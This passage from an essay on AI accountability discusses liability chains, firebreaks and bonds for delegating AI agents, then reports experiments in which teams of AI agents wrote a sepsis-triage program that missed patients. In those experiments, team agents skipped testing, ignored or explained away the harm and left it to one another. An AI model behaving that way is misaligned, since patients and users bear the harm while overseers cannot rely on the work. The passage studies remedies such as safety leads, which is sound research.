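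These doctrines work better for deciding who should pay than who is to blame, and the person blamed may have had little control over the outcome. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a fatal accident in 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car's automated system failed to identify a person with a bicycle and did not brake. After five years of dispute over whether Uber, the system's manufacturer or the safety driver was at fault, the case ended when the driver pleaded guilty to an endangerment charge. The plea was not necessarily unjust, because the driver's job was to watch the road, but the case shows how easily blame can fall on the person closest to the system.

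### Passing liability along a chain of AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply contract law's approach to chains of AI agents. Suppose agent A gives a task to B, which passes part of it to C. A has no contract with C. If C's mistake causes a loss, A therefore holds B liable, and B tries to recover the loss from C. B must also check C's work and give A a signed record of the check along with the result.

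This gives a sensible answer for Emil's missing condition. The testing sub-agent did what the assistant asked, so a claim for the damage would stop with the assistant. An AI agent has only the money someone gives it, so in practice a person or company would have to pay. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes a credential that names each agent's accountable human owner and what the agent may do, such as trade up to $50,000 in a set period.

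In a long chain, the person at the start cannot check every later step. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest *liability firebreaks*, fixed points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask its human principal for fresh authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user. For the cooperative, a firebreak before publication would have required either the assistant's supplier to guarantee the release or a member to approve it.

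They also propose that an agent deposit a bond before it starts work. The system treats the task as successful unless the client challenges the result within a set period by posting a matching bond. If they can't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses their bond. This arrangement suits errors that surface quickly. If the cooperative discovers the corrupted data after the period has ended, the agent keeps its bond, although its reputation suffers.

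A bond may improve work that the client cannot observe. Rauba and colleagues illustrate the principle with a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard he works. Hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds, but a miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard. Paying him $100 for a rich find gives him a reason, and raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. A supplier that could lose a bond has a similar reason to test its agents carefully. It is much less clear whether the prospect of losing a bond would change how a language model itself behaves.

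Tomašev and colleagues warn that requiring human approval can create a *moral crumple zone*, researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who has no real control over a system and is there mainly to absorb the blame. They add that people who get too many approval requests start approving them without reading them. They propose letting routine tasks run and requiring a written justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

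Tomašev and colleagues propose this design but report no trial of it. It would be easiest to introduce where one organisation governs every agent, as in the cooperative. Reid and colleagues distinguish this setting from shared platforms, where several organisations have to agree on the rules, and from the open internet, which has no central authority. They warn that some failures arise from interactions between agents that are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. For example, a contract between A and B is of little use if an agent that neither of them hired caused the damage.

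### When nobody on the team checks

Liability rules decide who pays after a harm, but responsibility also affects whether anyone tries to prevent it. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 12 tasks and found that teams achieved business goals better than single agents did, but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) investigated why and found that team members often left safety to one another.

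In one experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people. That would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

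Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

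Records of the sepsis runs suggested an explanation. Each agent in a team had a module to write, but none was assigned the program as a whole. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and therefore less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, and more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent.

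The researchers then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team came from testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it. Figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage left after accounting for these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
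| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, which listed safety requirements, before dividing the work. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found problems, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it worked by making each programmer more cautious. Combining the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy in both software tasks, though with Opus 4.6 it only partly closed the gap on news recommendations.

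Several natural ideas did not work reliably. Having agents review each other's code did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The group chat's average gain in the sepsis task was too uncertain to rule out chance. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system was also ineffective in that task, and worked less well than giving one agent that responsibility and the power to carry it out.

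The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. A Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from the transcripts. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements. The researchers could not assign testing or fixing at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the effect. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models were Claude models.

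A third set of tasks involved writing consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted help with dubious projects such as evading sanctions. The result was similar for the older Opus 4.1. With an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command who had authority over the team, the team wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did. Most of the newer models had smaller gaps to begin with.

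Naumov and Tao also concluded that giving one agent authority over the outcome prevents diffusion of responsibility, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the two results concern different kinds of diffusion. In the theorem, responsibility is diffuse when several agents could each have prevented the outcome, whereas in the experiments it is diffuse when agents that would have prevented a harm on their own fail to do so in a team. Either kind can occur without the other, because agents that share the power to prevent a harm may all use it, and an agent with sole power may do nothing.

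The cooperative could make one sub-agent responsible for the whole release and let it change any part or hold the release back. If that sub-agent had also received Emil's original message, it would have had a reason to look for the bug that the tests missed. The sub-agent could not compensate the customers, so the cooperative would also need to agree in advance who pays. If the cooperative names a member to answer for releases, that member needs enough time and authority to stop one.
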